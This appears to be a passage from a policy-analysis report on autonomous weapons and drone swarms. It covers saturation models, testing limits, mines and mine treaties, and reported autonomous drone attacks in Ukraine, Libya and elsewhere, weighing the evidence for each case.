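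Who chooses the targets depends on where the list of tasks comes from. UNIDIR gives the example of a human who picks a target and authorises the attack, leaving the swarm to decide only which drones to send, based on their distance and what they carry. In an American research programme called CODE, the drones suggested actions and a supervisor could approve or reject them. But a swarm could also fill the list with whatever its recognition software detects, and the same auction would then assign attacks on objects that no person had chosen.

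### Saturation and cheap mass

Coordination also lets drones arrive together and overwhelm a defence that can stop only a limited number at once. This is called saturation. If a defence can stop ten drones at a time and 12 arrive together, two get through. If 30 arrive together, 20 get through, so two and a half times as many drones produce ten times as many hits. If the same 30 come in three groups of ten, with enough time between groups for the defence to recover, none gets through. Real defences have a less exact limit, since interceptors miss and ammunition runs out.

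Saturating a defence takes many drones, but they don't have to be a swarm if the salvo is timed correctly. Scharre considered swarms of cheap, expendable machines in *Unleash the Swarm* (2015), before FPV drones became common in war. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (2025), Davis, a US Army colonel, uses two mathematical models of combat to argue that such machines have changed the value of numbers on the battlefield.

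The older model, developed by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, dates from the First World War and describes two forces that keep firing aimed shots at each other. The larger force has more shooters and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so its fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. If 200 soldiers meet 100 equally good ones and both sides fight to the end, the larger side wins with √(200² − 100²), or about 173, survivors. In a series of one-against-one duels, it would have only about 100 left. Under Lanchester's square law, a side therefore gains an advantage by gathering its forces together.

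Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, showed that missiles need a different model because they arrive in bursts and defenders can shoot some of them down. In a simple form, his salvo equation is:

ships lost = (accurate missiles fired − missiles stopped) / hits needed to disable a ship

If a fleet can stop ten missiles and each ship takes two hits to disable, 12 accurate missiles disable one ship and 30 disable ten. Losses rise quickly once the attack exceeds what the defence can stop, and a weaker fleet that fires first can defeat a stronger one. Putting many valuable ships in one place may then be a mistake.

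Davis treats drones as salvo weapons and concludes that the salvo model and Lanchester's law both apply, at different times. In Davis's view, troops should stay spread out while enemy drones and sensors can reach them. Once they have suppressed those threats, they can gather to take an objective, in line with Lanchester's law, and then disperse again. But the salvo model fits piloted FPV drones less well than Davis suggests. A crew that sends one drone, checks the result and sends another never puts 12 in the air at once. Thirty piloted drones arriving together need 30 pilots, which helps explain why armies want one operator to supervise many drones.

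Davis also argues from cost. He estimates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs more than 130 FPV drones, so even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the drones achieve 13 times as much for the money. This estimate treats every drone hit as equal to a missile hit and leaves out the pilots' time. The advantage could still be large after correcting for both, and Davis says that Ukraine can afford to make four million drones a year. The Pentagon has since funded the idea through a US$1 billion Drone Dominance Program, which tested reusable bomber drones from eight suppliers, six of them Ukrainian, in November 2026, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* (2026).

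UNIDIR is less sure that swarms will be cheap. A drone that can search, recognise targets, navigate and communicate with its neighbours needs more equipment than one that a pilot steers, and UNIDIR warns that a whole swarm may cost as much as a single advanced machine. Onboard computing has become cheaper since 2020, which weakens the objection. Still, Davis's calculation uses the price of ordinary FPVs, which is a poor guide to the cost of a swarm.

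The cost of interceptors also matters. Navies shoot down drones with missiles and guns that cost less than the American SM-3 interceptor, which is built to hit ballistic missiles in space. Davis's comparison of the SM-3, at more than $15 million, with Houthi drones costing $2,000 to $20,000 is therefore unfair, though it gives a ratio of at least 750 to 1. But even a $1 million interceptor would cost 50 times as much as the most expensive of those drones. A navy may accept that cost to protect a warship worth far more, as long as it doesn't run out of interceptors.

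Cheap interceptor drones could change this. Davis describes Ukrainian models that crash into enemy drones and cost a fraction of what older air defences do. If the defence in the example could afford to stop 28 drones instead of ten, only two from an attack of 30 would again get through. Low prices help defenders build more interceptors as well as helping attackers build more drones, so large numbers of cheap drones don't necessarily favour the attacker.

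Davis calls jamming essential but doubts it will solve the problem. He reports that both sides in Ukraine often adapt to a new measure in less than 12 weeks, and that a jammer's signal can reveal its position and expose it to enemy fire. He expects lasers and microwave weapons to protect mostly fixed sites for now, because they need so much power. Against a swarm, however, jamming can cut the links between drones as well as the link to a pilot. Without the links between drones, the swarm may become a salvo.

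### Why testing each drone is not enough

An engineer can test one drone many times and measure how often it makes a mistake. That figure doesn't show how often a group of the same drones will make one. Suppose a drone mistakes a certain kind of tractor for a gun 5 percent of the time, and five such drones observe one tractor and share their results. The chance that the group attacks it depends on the rule that combines their answers:

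- If at least three must agree, and their mistakes are unrelated, the group attacks about 0.1 percent of the time.
- If one drone's detection is enough, it attacks about 23 percent of the time.
- If three must agree but all five run the same software and make the same mistakes, the figure is back at about 5 percent.

The individual drones are identical in all three cases. Even testing the whole group on an easy range might not reveal the difference, because the drones may make mistakes together only when something unusual fools all of them.

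Testing the whole group is necessary, but nobody can test every situation. If each drone can be searching, following something, attacking or out of contact, ten drones have about a million combinations of these states and 20 have about a trillion. Terrain, weather, delayed messages and the enemy's tricks multiply the number of situations further. Simulations can cover far more cases than flight tests, but they include only the problems that somebody thought of.

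UNIDIR found no general method for working out a group's behaviour from the rules its members follow. Some experts consider emergent behaviour inherently unpredictable, while others think engineers can predict simple patterns, or control them through careful design and modelling. A swarm is more predictable if each drone has a library of approved behaviours from which the operator selects one. This makes testing easier, but the library may contain nothing suitable for a situation its programmers didn't expect.

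Engineers can guarantee some limits without predicting how the swarm will behave. If each drone reliably stays within a set area, the whole swarm will too, however the drones interact. This limit does little to protect people inside the area. A rule such as "no more than one attack on each vehicle" is harder to guarantee, because two drones that lose contact with each other may assign themselves the same vehicle.

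Learning during a mission would make testing harder still. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that can change its own program during use almost certainly can't pass the tests armed forces must carry out before fielding it. A swarm can avoid this problem by running on fixed rules. In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues raise two concerns that apply even to such a swarm: how an armed drone behaves after it loses contact with its swarm or leader, and whether people can follow the group's "reasoning" well enough to supervise it or correct it afterwards. If a swarm attacks the wrong vehicle, investigators might find that every drone worked as designed and still not know which rule to change.

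## Which explosive devices already decide when to explode?

The drones described so far need a camera and trained software to attack without a person's approval, while a buried mine needs only a pressure plate. Such different devices can be compared by asking who or what triggers the attack and who chose its time and victim. For a moving weapon, the trigger here means whatever commits it to the attack, since the charge usually explodes on impact no matter who is in control.

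| Device | What triggers the attack | Who chose the time | Who chose the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-detonated charge | A person, by wire or radio | That person | That person, if they can see the target |
| Pressure mine | The weight of a person or vehicle | Nobody | Nobody; a soldier chose only the place |
| Sensor-triggered mine | Sensor readings that match a target profile | Nobody | Nobody; designers chose a kind of target |
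| Drone lying in wait beside a road | A pilot watching by video, or recognition software | The pilot, or nobody | The pilot, or software within a category |
| Explosive ground robot or boat | Usually a remote operator | The operator | The operator |
| Loitering munition | An operator, or a match with a target profile | The operator, or nobody | The operator, or software within a category |

The first two devices could be the same charge in the same hole. A soldier who watches the road and sets off the charge with a switch can let a bus pass, but one who lays a pressure mine can no longer decide whether it explodes once he walks away.

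The last three can move to a different row without any change in their physical form. If a pilot lands a drone beside a road, watches through its camera and takes off when an army truck appears, the drone works like a command-detonated charge that can chase its target. If recognition software monitors the camera instead, the drone works like a sensor-triggered mine with a range of several kilometres, and a driver on the road could not tell which kind it was.

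### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers at air bases deep inside Russia with small drones smuggled in by truck. Its security service, the SBU, spent 18 months preparing the operation and recruited drivers who did not know what they were carrying, according to Forces News, a British military news service. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, reports that the drones were hidden in the roofs of wooden houses on the trucks. When the trucks were within a few kilometres of the bases, the Ukrainians opened the roofs remotely. The drones had lain hidden near their targets, as mines do, but people chose when to attack.

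People also seem to have done most of the steering. Forces News, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that trained pilots remotely guided 117 drones. Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, concluded from an image of the control software that the drones could fly to preset points by themselves and that pilots probably took over near the aircraft. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports that ArduPilot, a widely available autopilot program, kept drones on course when pilots temporarily lost the signal.

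The SBU said that some drones lost contact and continued along a planned route using artificial intelligence. An ordinary autopilot can follow a planned route, so this statement does not establish that software chose any aircraft to attack. Euromaidan Press' *At least 150 AI-guided Ukrainian drones strike 41 Russian aircraft* repeats a stronger but unconfirmed claim from another outlet, Clash Report, that Ukrainian intelligence had trained AI to recognise the bombers and dive at them automatically.

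If it is true, any drone that found its own bomber after losing its pilot was acting as an autonomous weapon, though in unusually favourable conditions. The planners knew which bases they were attacking, and a parked bomber stays still and looks little like a civilian vehicle. The SBU claimed 41 aircraft, close to the "more than 40" in CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, while Lawfare reported that independent assessments had so far identified only about a dozen. Neither count separates aircraft hit by pilots from any hit by software, so we can't tell from them how much the software contributed.

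### The pager explosions

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon, many of them carried by members of Hezbollah, an armed group and political party. Israeli intelligence had made the pagers for Hezbollah and hidden explosive inside, according to *Well, it Depends*, an article from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy. The article reports that the explosions killed 12 people, including two children, and injured nearly 3,000, mostly in the hands and face. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day.

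An encrypted message first armed the charge in each pager. The holder could then set it off by pressing two buttons to read the message, much as a person sets off a mine by stepping on it, or the attacker could set it off by sending a second message. Israel chose the day in either case, and no AI is known to have chosen the victims.

Israel targeted the people to whom Hezbollah would give pagers, but it could not check who was holding each pager when it exploded or who was standing next to them. The Lieber Institute's *Exploding Pagers and the Law* raises the same concern. Someone who sets a time bomb likewise chooses when it will explode without knowing who will be there. Remote control therefore gives a person control over who is harmed only if that person can see the potential victims. A drone pilot who marks a truck and lets software fly the last 500 metres may know far more about the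 target than someone who detonates thousands of devices at once.

### Were mines the first autonomous weapons?

The argument that they were has four premises:

1. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it selects and attacks targets by itself.
2. A soldier activates a mine by laying and arming it.
3. The mine then explodes in response to something its fuse measures, such as weight, and nobody approves the explosion.
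4. Responding to such a measurement counts as selecting a target.

The ICRC accepts this reasoning, except for mines that a soldier detonates by command. The historian Richard Dunley applies it to sea mines, a much older weapon. He recalls in *Mines* a delegation at an international conference whose neutral country had lost between five and six hundred civilians to them. In 1907 governments agreed that sea mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them, so the first rules on such weapons are more than a century old. Dunley considers early arms control for mines a failure.

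The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. In *An Ethical Mine Field?* (2024), the German political scientist Sauer argues that a tripwire mine is only ever on or off and so selects nothing. He does see crude autonomy in anti-tank mines whose sensors distinguish between targets. His example is the PARM, a German mine from the Cold War that stands beside a road and fires at the side of a passing tank when the tank presses on a thin cable. A car can normally cross the cable safely. Sauer's distinction is hard to maintain, because most pedestrians weigh too little to set off even an ordinary anti-tank mine. If letting a car pass counts as selection, letting a pedestrian pass probably should too.

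Even if all four premises are true, mines may not be much of a precedent for drones. A mine stays in one place, so soldiers can map it and fence it off, while a drone can search several square kilometres. A mine's trigger is also fixed, so the same weight has much the same effect each time, and engineers can test for it. Recognition software has to interpret a picture, so its results are less consistent. These differences make a drone's victims harder to predict at launch.

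Over time, however, a mine is less predictable than a flying drone. The drone runs out of power within hours, while a mine can kill someone who was not yet born when a soldier laid it. A drone that waits on the ground and recognises its own targets could remain dangerous for longer than a flying drone and strike much farther away than a mine.

Interpretation can also make a mine safer. Sauer imagines a PARM with AI that fires only at an object that is heavy enough and looks, sounds, and gives off heat like a particular Russian tank. Soldiers could switch it off remotely. Sauer concludes that it would be better than the existing mine, which might fire at a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre. That is convincing if the alternative is the existing mine, but using the smarter mine instead of a soldier watching the road still removes a human decision. An army might also trust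 the smarter mine enough to place it where it would never have placed the existing one.

Sauer also asks how reliable such a mine would have to be, and whether one wrong trigger in a million would be good enough. If an army lined a road with 100 of these mines and 1,000 civilian vehicles used it each day, every mine would assess every vehicle, making 100,000 assessments a day. At one error in a million, the mines would attack a civilian vehicle about every ten days, and at one in ten million, about every 100 days. Even a very small error rate can be too high for a device that stays switched on.

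### How the mine treaties deal with a missing decision

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, bans its members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. It defines such a mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" (text reproduced by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service). Lawyers call this victim activation. The treaty does not cover mines that a human operator detonates. Human Rights Watch (2018) explains that victim-activated mines are a greater threat than these because no operator controls when they explode or whom they kill.

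The quality of the sensor does not affect this test. A mine whose software recognised enemy uniforms perfectly would still explode because a person was present, so a member state could not use it. The mine would pass the test if the software only alerted a soldier, who then looked at the picture and detonated the charge.

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines does not cover anti-vehicle mines, although these also explode without anyone's approval. It therefore bans mines that explode without a human decision only if they are designed to target people. The ICRC proposes a similar division for autonomous weapons, with a ban on those that target people and limits on those that target objects.

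*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a CCW protocol usually called Amended Protocol II, is older and covers a wider range of devices. It has 106 parties, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. The protocol mostly regulates these weapons instead of banning them, and it makes up for the lack of a human decision to detonate by limiting where and for how long a mine can explode. Soldiers who lay anti-personnel mines by hand must generally keep them in a marked, fenced and monitored area, or use mines that destroy themselves.

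An army that scatters mines from a distance can't easily fence them. The protocol calls these "remotely delivered mines" and includes mines dropped from aircraft, which would seem to cover drones. At most 10 percent of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. For anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible". For both types, the army must record the area and warn civilians, unless circumstances prevent a warning.

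The ICRC points out that several of these rules apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine, as if the attack began then. When laying the mine, the soldier or commander has to consider who might set it off later. The ICRC applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons and wants limits on how long and over what area they operate. Governments have also discussed such limits in the CCW talks.

These rules fit drones imperfectly. The protocol defines a mine as a munition "placed under, on or near the ground" that a person or vehicle sets off. A drone that sits beside a road and explodes when somebody approaches arguably meets this definition. A loitering munition with the same sensor and software does not, because nobody has placed it on the ground. A drone that waits on the ground, takes off and chases its victim is harder to classify.

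The pagers caused a similar dispute. Under the protocol, a booby-trap "functions unexpectedly when a person disturbs or approaches an apparently harmless object" or when a person does something that seems safe. "Other devices" are hand-placed munitions set off manually, by remote control or after a delay. The law professor Stefan Talmon put the pagers closer to "other devices" because the trigger was probably remote. Opinio Juris' *Is it Cake?* (2024) replies that a booby-trap has to explode when its victim performs an apparently safe act, but that the act need not trigger the explosion.

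Article 7(2), an important prohibition, applies to both categories. It bans harmless-looking portable objects that are "specifically designed and constructed to contain explosive material". Israel and Lebanon are both parties to the protocol, according to Just Security. *Israel's Use of Exploding Pagers May Violate International Law* (Giacomo, 2024) quotes Brian Finucane of the International Crisis Group as seeing "a strong basis" for concluding that Israel broke this rule. The United States reads the rule more narrowly, as banning mass production but allowing soldiers to adapt existing objects, according to Just Security's *Article 7(2) of Amended Protocol II on Conventional Weapons*. That reading may not help Israel much if its intelligence service had the pagers specially made. But Lincoln Daily News' *Did Middle East device attack violate international law?* (2024) reports that the law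 professor Laurie Blank considered the attack "most likely lawful" and doubted that it involved booby-traps at all.

### Countries leaving the mine ban

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Ottawa Convention, the first countries to do so. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it. According to the mine-clearance charity MAG, the Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, and it expected Finland's to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. In *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025), Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs gives the country's defence needs as the reason and promises to keep supporting the treaty's humanitarian goals.

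Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The article summarises the latest Landmine Monitor, an annual report by campaigners for the ban on these mines.

Ukraine has not withdrawn, but in July 2025 it announced that it would suspend the treaty during its war with Russia. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) argues that the treaty does not allow suspension, least of all in wartime, and that Ukraine is breaking it by making and using new anti-personnel mines, some of which drones deliver. The treaty still binds 162 countries, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently.

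The same report counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, about 10 percent more than the year before. The National reports that 84 percent were civilians. The total includes victims of other leftover explosives. The increase was mainly in Myanmar and among refugees returning to Syria, so the European withdrawals do not explain it.

A country that leaves the Ottawa Convention is still bound by Amended Protocol II if it has joined it, so its mines must still meet the protocol's rules on fencing, recording and self-destruction. But the country can then build an anti-personnel mine that uses AI to recognise people, which the Ottawa Convention forbids its members to do however well the software works.

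## What have autonomous drones and swarms done in war?

Autonomous attacks are hard to document because a drone without a radio link sends back no video and usually destroys itself at the end of its flight. Witnesses can't tell whether a pilot was steering. Only a few public reports describe drones that may have chosen their own targets in combat, and the evidence varies in quality.

Wreckage is the best evidence, particularly if a computer survives, because investigators may be able to recover what its makers trained it to attack. A government knows what its own forces did but may exaggerate or conceal it. A developer knows its product but may exaggerate what it can do in order to sell it. The reliability of a press report depends on the people its reporters interviewed, and many articles can repeat the same interview. The three best-known cases from Ukraine each became public through one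 publication: New Scientist, the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times.

### Libya and Gaza

In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones had attacked retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in Libya the year before. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter used as a loitering munition, and wrote that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or establish that those in Libya had flown in an autonomous mode, though many newspapers took the report to mean that a machine had killed people on its own. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. The report is weak evidence about who or what chose the targets.

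Press reports from later in 2021 said that the Israeli army had used a drone swarm in Gaza that May to find and attack Hamas fighters. The reports did not make clear how much the drones coordinated among themselves or who approved each attack. Bates and Quick said in 2025 that they had seen no true swarming anywhere, so they evidently did not count this case as true swarming.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

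In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claimed that ten drones using his technology had found and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the final decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut.

According to the Ukrainian news site TSN, citing New Scientist, ten quadcopters in the test supposedly flew three to five kilometres to the front line in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for targets and attacked them. TSN adds that nobody could contact the drones or see their video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026).

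Afterwards the unit sent piloted drones to inspect the area. According to Kokhanovskyy, the ten drones had hit several soldiers and a truck. But there is no recording of the attack, he was not present, and he did not name the unit. The inspection could show that people were dead but not what had killed them, because artillery and ordinary drones were also killing people in Chasiv Yar. Video of the same ground from just before the test would have made the claim much stronger.

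The date is also uncertain. TSN describes the test as part of a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a smaller local attack in 2024.

The Ukrainian defence ministry did not answer questions about the test, and for now the case rests on a second-hand claim from a developer, Kokhanovskyy. He had some reason to promote his technology, though he also said that the army never adopted this way of using it.

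If it is true, people assigned these drones an area but set hardly any limit on what they could attack inside it. Kokhanovskyy said they would kill whatever they saw. This would be the closest known case to a weapon with no set limit, and its victims could include soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender.

### Swarmer's drones in Ukraine

The evidence for small swarms in combat is better, although it also comes from people with an interest in the result. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukraine had been using swarm attacks for most of the past year. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces*, the Journal's sources were a senior Ukrainian officer and representatives of Swarmer, the company that makes the software. One officer said his unit had used the software more than 100 times.

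These swarms are small, typically a reconnaissance drone and two bombers, though Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reports that some units have launched up to eight drones at once. The bombers are large quadcopters that can each drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench.

The crew consists of a planner, a navigator and an operator, where a conventional mission would need nine people. With three drones, that is still one person per drone. Giving the same crew more drones would save more labor. At the time, Swarmer had successfully tested up to 25 drones and was preparing to test 100.

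*Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article based on the Journal's reporting, gives the clearest account of how the operator and the drones divide the work. The operator sets a zone for the swarm to search, sees possible targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, and orders the strike. The drones then calculate when each bomber should attack, based on its distance to the target, remaining battery power and supply of bombs. They also choose their own paths and stay apart from one another. The operator can abort the mission.

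Other summaries of the same newspaper report suggest that people decide less. Ukrainska Pravda writes that the reconnaissance drone identifies the target. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a person marks the area to attack and the drones carry out the strike without ongoing human intervention. That would make the swarm an autonomous weapon. The more detailed account suggests it isn't, because the operator orders strikes on marked targets, but public evidence doesn't show how every unit uses the software.

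Even then, a single approval can cover many decisions. The bombers' software decides whether another bomb is needed, and they keep attacking until it detects that the target has been destroyed. Two fully loaded bombers could drop 50 bombs after one order. If the software fails to detect that a trench is already destroyed, the drones may bomb people who have come to help the wounded.

The operator may also be slow to stop them. To make the swarm harder to jam, the system lets the operator transmit only once a minute. A bomber flying at ten metres a second would cover 600 metres between transmissions.

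Some analysts considered this the first consistent use of swarm technology in combat. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said it was not yet a full-scale swarm in the strictest sense but that even limited coordination was a milestone, Firstpost reports. The drones adjust to one another, which makes them a swarm by the ordinary definition, but three drones are too few to show whether the same methods would work with hundreds.

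The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that Ukrainian forces first used Swarmer's software to lay mines, about a year before the Journal's article.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 Russia attacked petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, with waves of drones. One group of about six small fixed-wing drones flew towards a station 14 kilometres from the front line. At least one was a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone. No drone in the group was transmitting radio signals.

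Operators had sent the drones towards the station. As one approached, its software selected a target, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed and hit the side of a block of flats, Hindustan Times reports. People had taken shelter close by, and the explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

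In its first statement, carried by the Ukrainian news site RegioNews, the regional administration said a drone had hit the grounds of a petrol station. At that point officials had counted two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. They did not mention autonomy, which became public seven weeks later, when the New York Times published its investigation on 24 August.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news outlet working in exile, reports that Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined wreckage from the fatal drone and from other Molniyas that had struck the city. The drones carried video cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. It wasn't encrypted, so they could view the pictures of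 terrain that the drone used to stay on course. They said the code showed what kinds of objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

Each finding would be weak evidence on its own. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone with no antenna might be following a programmed route to fixed coordinates. A camera and an Nvidia computer could serve only for navigation. The code is the strongest evidence because a drone that only had to fly to coordinates would not need software that recognises propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the system to the Times as a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to track particular objects.

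Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Because her claim covers only documented civilian deaths caused by Russian drones, it does not conflict with Kokhanovskyy's claim about Russian soldiers or with the long history of mines. Rzeczpospolita adds that her judgement depended on the findings being confirmed. She was more definite about the Nvidia computer, which she called the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with such systems, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) omits the limit to civilians, saying experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

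Parts of the account are inferred. Times reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks and photographed the computers inside. Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photograph was its product, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Meduza reports that the computer in the drone that struck the city was readable, while Tu.no writes that Ukraine analysed computers from drones that did not explode. Investigators may therefore have read the code on a drone of the same kind and assumed that the fatal one carried it too. That assumption is reasonable for drones with the same unusual design, but it is less certain than evidence from the fatal drone's own computer.

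The code also can't show which object the software had locked on to in the last seconds, only what it could attack. The point of impact doesn't identify the target either, because the drone hit a wall. The software might have recognised a propane tank and steered badly, or mistaken something on the building for a tank. A record of the drone's video or detections could show which happened, but none is public.

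The people who examined the wreckage were also Ukrainian, and Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian use of such weapons, so an independent examination of a recovered drone would help. Still, this case is much better supported than those in Libya or Chasiv Yar, because it has physical evidence and named experts. The evidence is strong that Russia has sent drones with autonomous targeting into a city, and somewhat weaker that the software chose a target in this attack.

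People still made an important choice, since they picked the petrol station. Although a petrol station doesn't move, the drone may have needed to recognise objects there to strike accurately. A drone that navigates by comparing terrain with stored pictures may arrive some distance from the intended point, and recognising a tank at the station would let it correct the error. If nobody had chosen the individual tank, the drone would still be an autonomous weapon, but it might have searched only a small area.

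The six drones were probably a salvo rather than a swarm. They could not have shared information by radio if none of them was transmitting, and no one has reported that they coordinated any other way. They were also a small part of that day's attack. The Ukrainian news site Irtafax reports that the defenders brought down 58 drones over Zaporizhzhia, including Molniyas, Shaheds and FPV drones.

Russia does not appear to have answered the investigation publicly. Before the strike, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov had said that Russian forces hit only military or "near-military" targets, according to the Russian news portal Rambler. Ukrainian officials counted more than 200 petrol stations attacked in June and July, the Greek broadcaster Skai reports. Zaporizhzhia's deputy mayor, Regina Kharchenko, said that the stations had no military importance and that the city had suffered 54 such attacks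 in the 24 days up to 27 July. Those attacks killed four people, probably including the three victims of the Molniya strike on 6 July.

Nobody has shown that most of those attacks were autonomous. Russia was deliberately attacking petrol stations with several kinds of weapon, so civilians there were in danger regardless of the drones' software, though the software may explain why one drone came down where it did.

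### What both armies were doing by late 2026

By late 2026 both armies routinely used software to follow a target that a person had chosen. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units fly The Fourth Law's guided drone. Ukraine claims that successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in 2026. That claim is mainly or entirely about this kind of guidance, since the defence ministry says a human still makes the decision.

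The ministry has not said how many strikes it started from. A tenfold rise could mean going from 100 a month to 1,000, or from 1,000 to 10,000. Ukraine can make about four million drones a year, by Davis's estimate, so 1,000 strikes would equal about 0.3 percent of a month's production and 10,000 about 3 percent. The comparison period is also unclear. If the ministry compared the total through the end of September with the total for January, the rise would be ninefold even if the number of strikes was the same every month. A monthly comparison seems more likely, but the published claim is not enough to confirm it.

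Guided drones were probably rare at first, since the AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 equalled only about half a percent of that year's output. Even if their use has since grown a lot, they may still be in the minority. Judging how common they are would require monthly counts of guided launches and of all drone launches.

Russia's use of automatic recognition is less well documented. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, told the BBC that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia and AI-equipped Gerans (Russia's name for its Shahed-type drones) against Kyiv. According to UNN's summary of the interview, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), he also said that automatic recognition was still making a significant number of errors. Russia plans to make more Gerans and cheap cruise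 missiles in 2027 and to put AI into them.

Lee's account is consistent with the recovered wreckage, but the summary gives no error rate and doesn't explain what the AI in a Geran does. Ukrainian intelligence reports finding Nvidia modules in the V2U, a version of the Shahed and the S-71M cruise missile. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports them in other Russian drones as well. But the same computer can be used for navigation alone, so the number of modules recovered shows how widely Russia uses onboard computing, not how often its drones choose their own targets.

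Ukraine says that Russia has tested autonomous AI drones around Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, by then Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza reports no known deaths from those attacks, but a drone that sends back no video can kill someone without its operators learning of it.

Fedorov's statement is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's stated restrictions. Representatives of Ukrainian defence companies told journalists in June that the government prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Taken literally, this would ban the guided drones that the defence ministry recommends for purchase, so the representatives probably meant that software may not decide to attack. The Crimea tests would then need an exemption, unless the rule applies only to regular use. Kokhanovskyy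 said officials were discussing with the industry whether to relax the rule.

The table separates the main functions by how well public evidence supports their use in combat.

| Function | State of use | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Following a target that a person has marked | Routine on both sides | Official statements, public tests and reports from many units |
| Coordinating an attack by three to eight drones | Regular in some Ukrainian units by 2025 | A Ukrainian officer and the software's maker |
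| Choosing an object within a set area and category | Rare or experimental, on both sides | Russian wreckage and a former Ukrainian minister's statement |
| Hunting people in an area with almost no other limit | Claimed once | A developer who was not present |
| Coordinating dozens or hundreds of drones in an attack | Not documented in combat | Tests and company plans |

Drones that choose their own targets may seem rare partly because few cases are discovered. The Zaporizhzhia case became public because some drones failed to explode and Russia had not encrypted their software. According to CSIS, Ukraine encrypts the software on many of its drones to stop Russia from copying it. Russia could do the same. Investigators who recovered a drone with a camera, a computer and no antenna might then be unable to show whether it had chosen its own target.

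## How do these weapons blur the line between human and machine decisions?

When a drone picks its own target, people have still decided much about the attack, but they did so earlier and in general terms. A pilot who steers an FPV drone into a truck judges that truck at that moment, while people who prepare an autonomous drone have to judge trucks in general, without knowing which one it will find.

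### Where the decisions go

A pilot about to hit a truck has to answer at least five questions. If software carries out the attack, people have to answer each of them at some other point in the process. Armies and manufacturers rarely publish who sets each limit, so the third column shows who probably does.

| What the pilot asks | What replaces the answer | Who decides | What they cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
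| Is that an army truck? | Labelled training pictures | Engineers and the people who label the pictures | What enemy trucks will look like on the day |
| May I attack it? | A target category | Commanders and developers | What a particular truck is carrying, and for whom |
| Am I sure enough? | A required confidence score | Developers, or the unit if the software allows it | How many harmless trucks the drone will meet |
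| Is anybody else nearby? | A search area and a time limit | The officer who plans the mission | Who will be there when the drone arrives |
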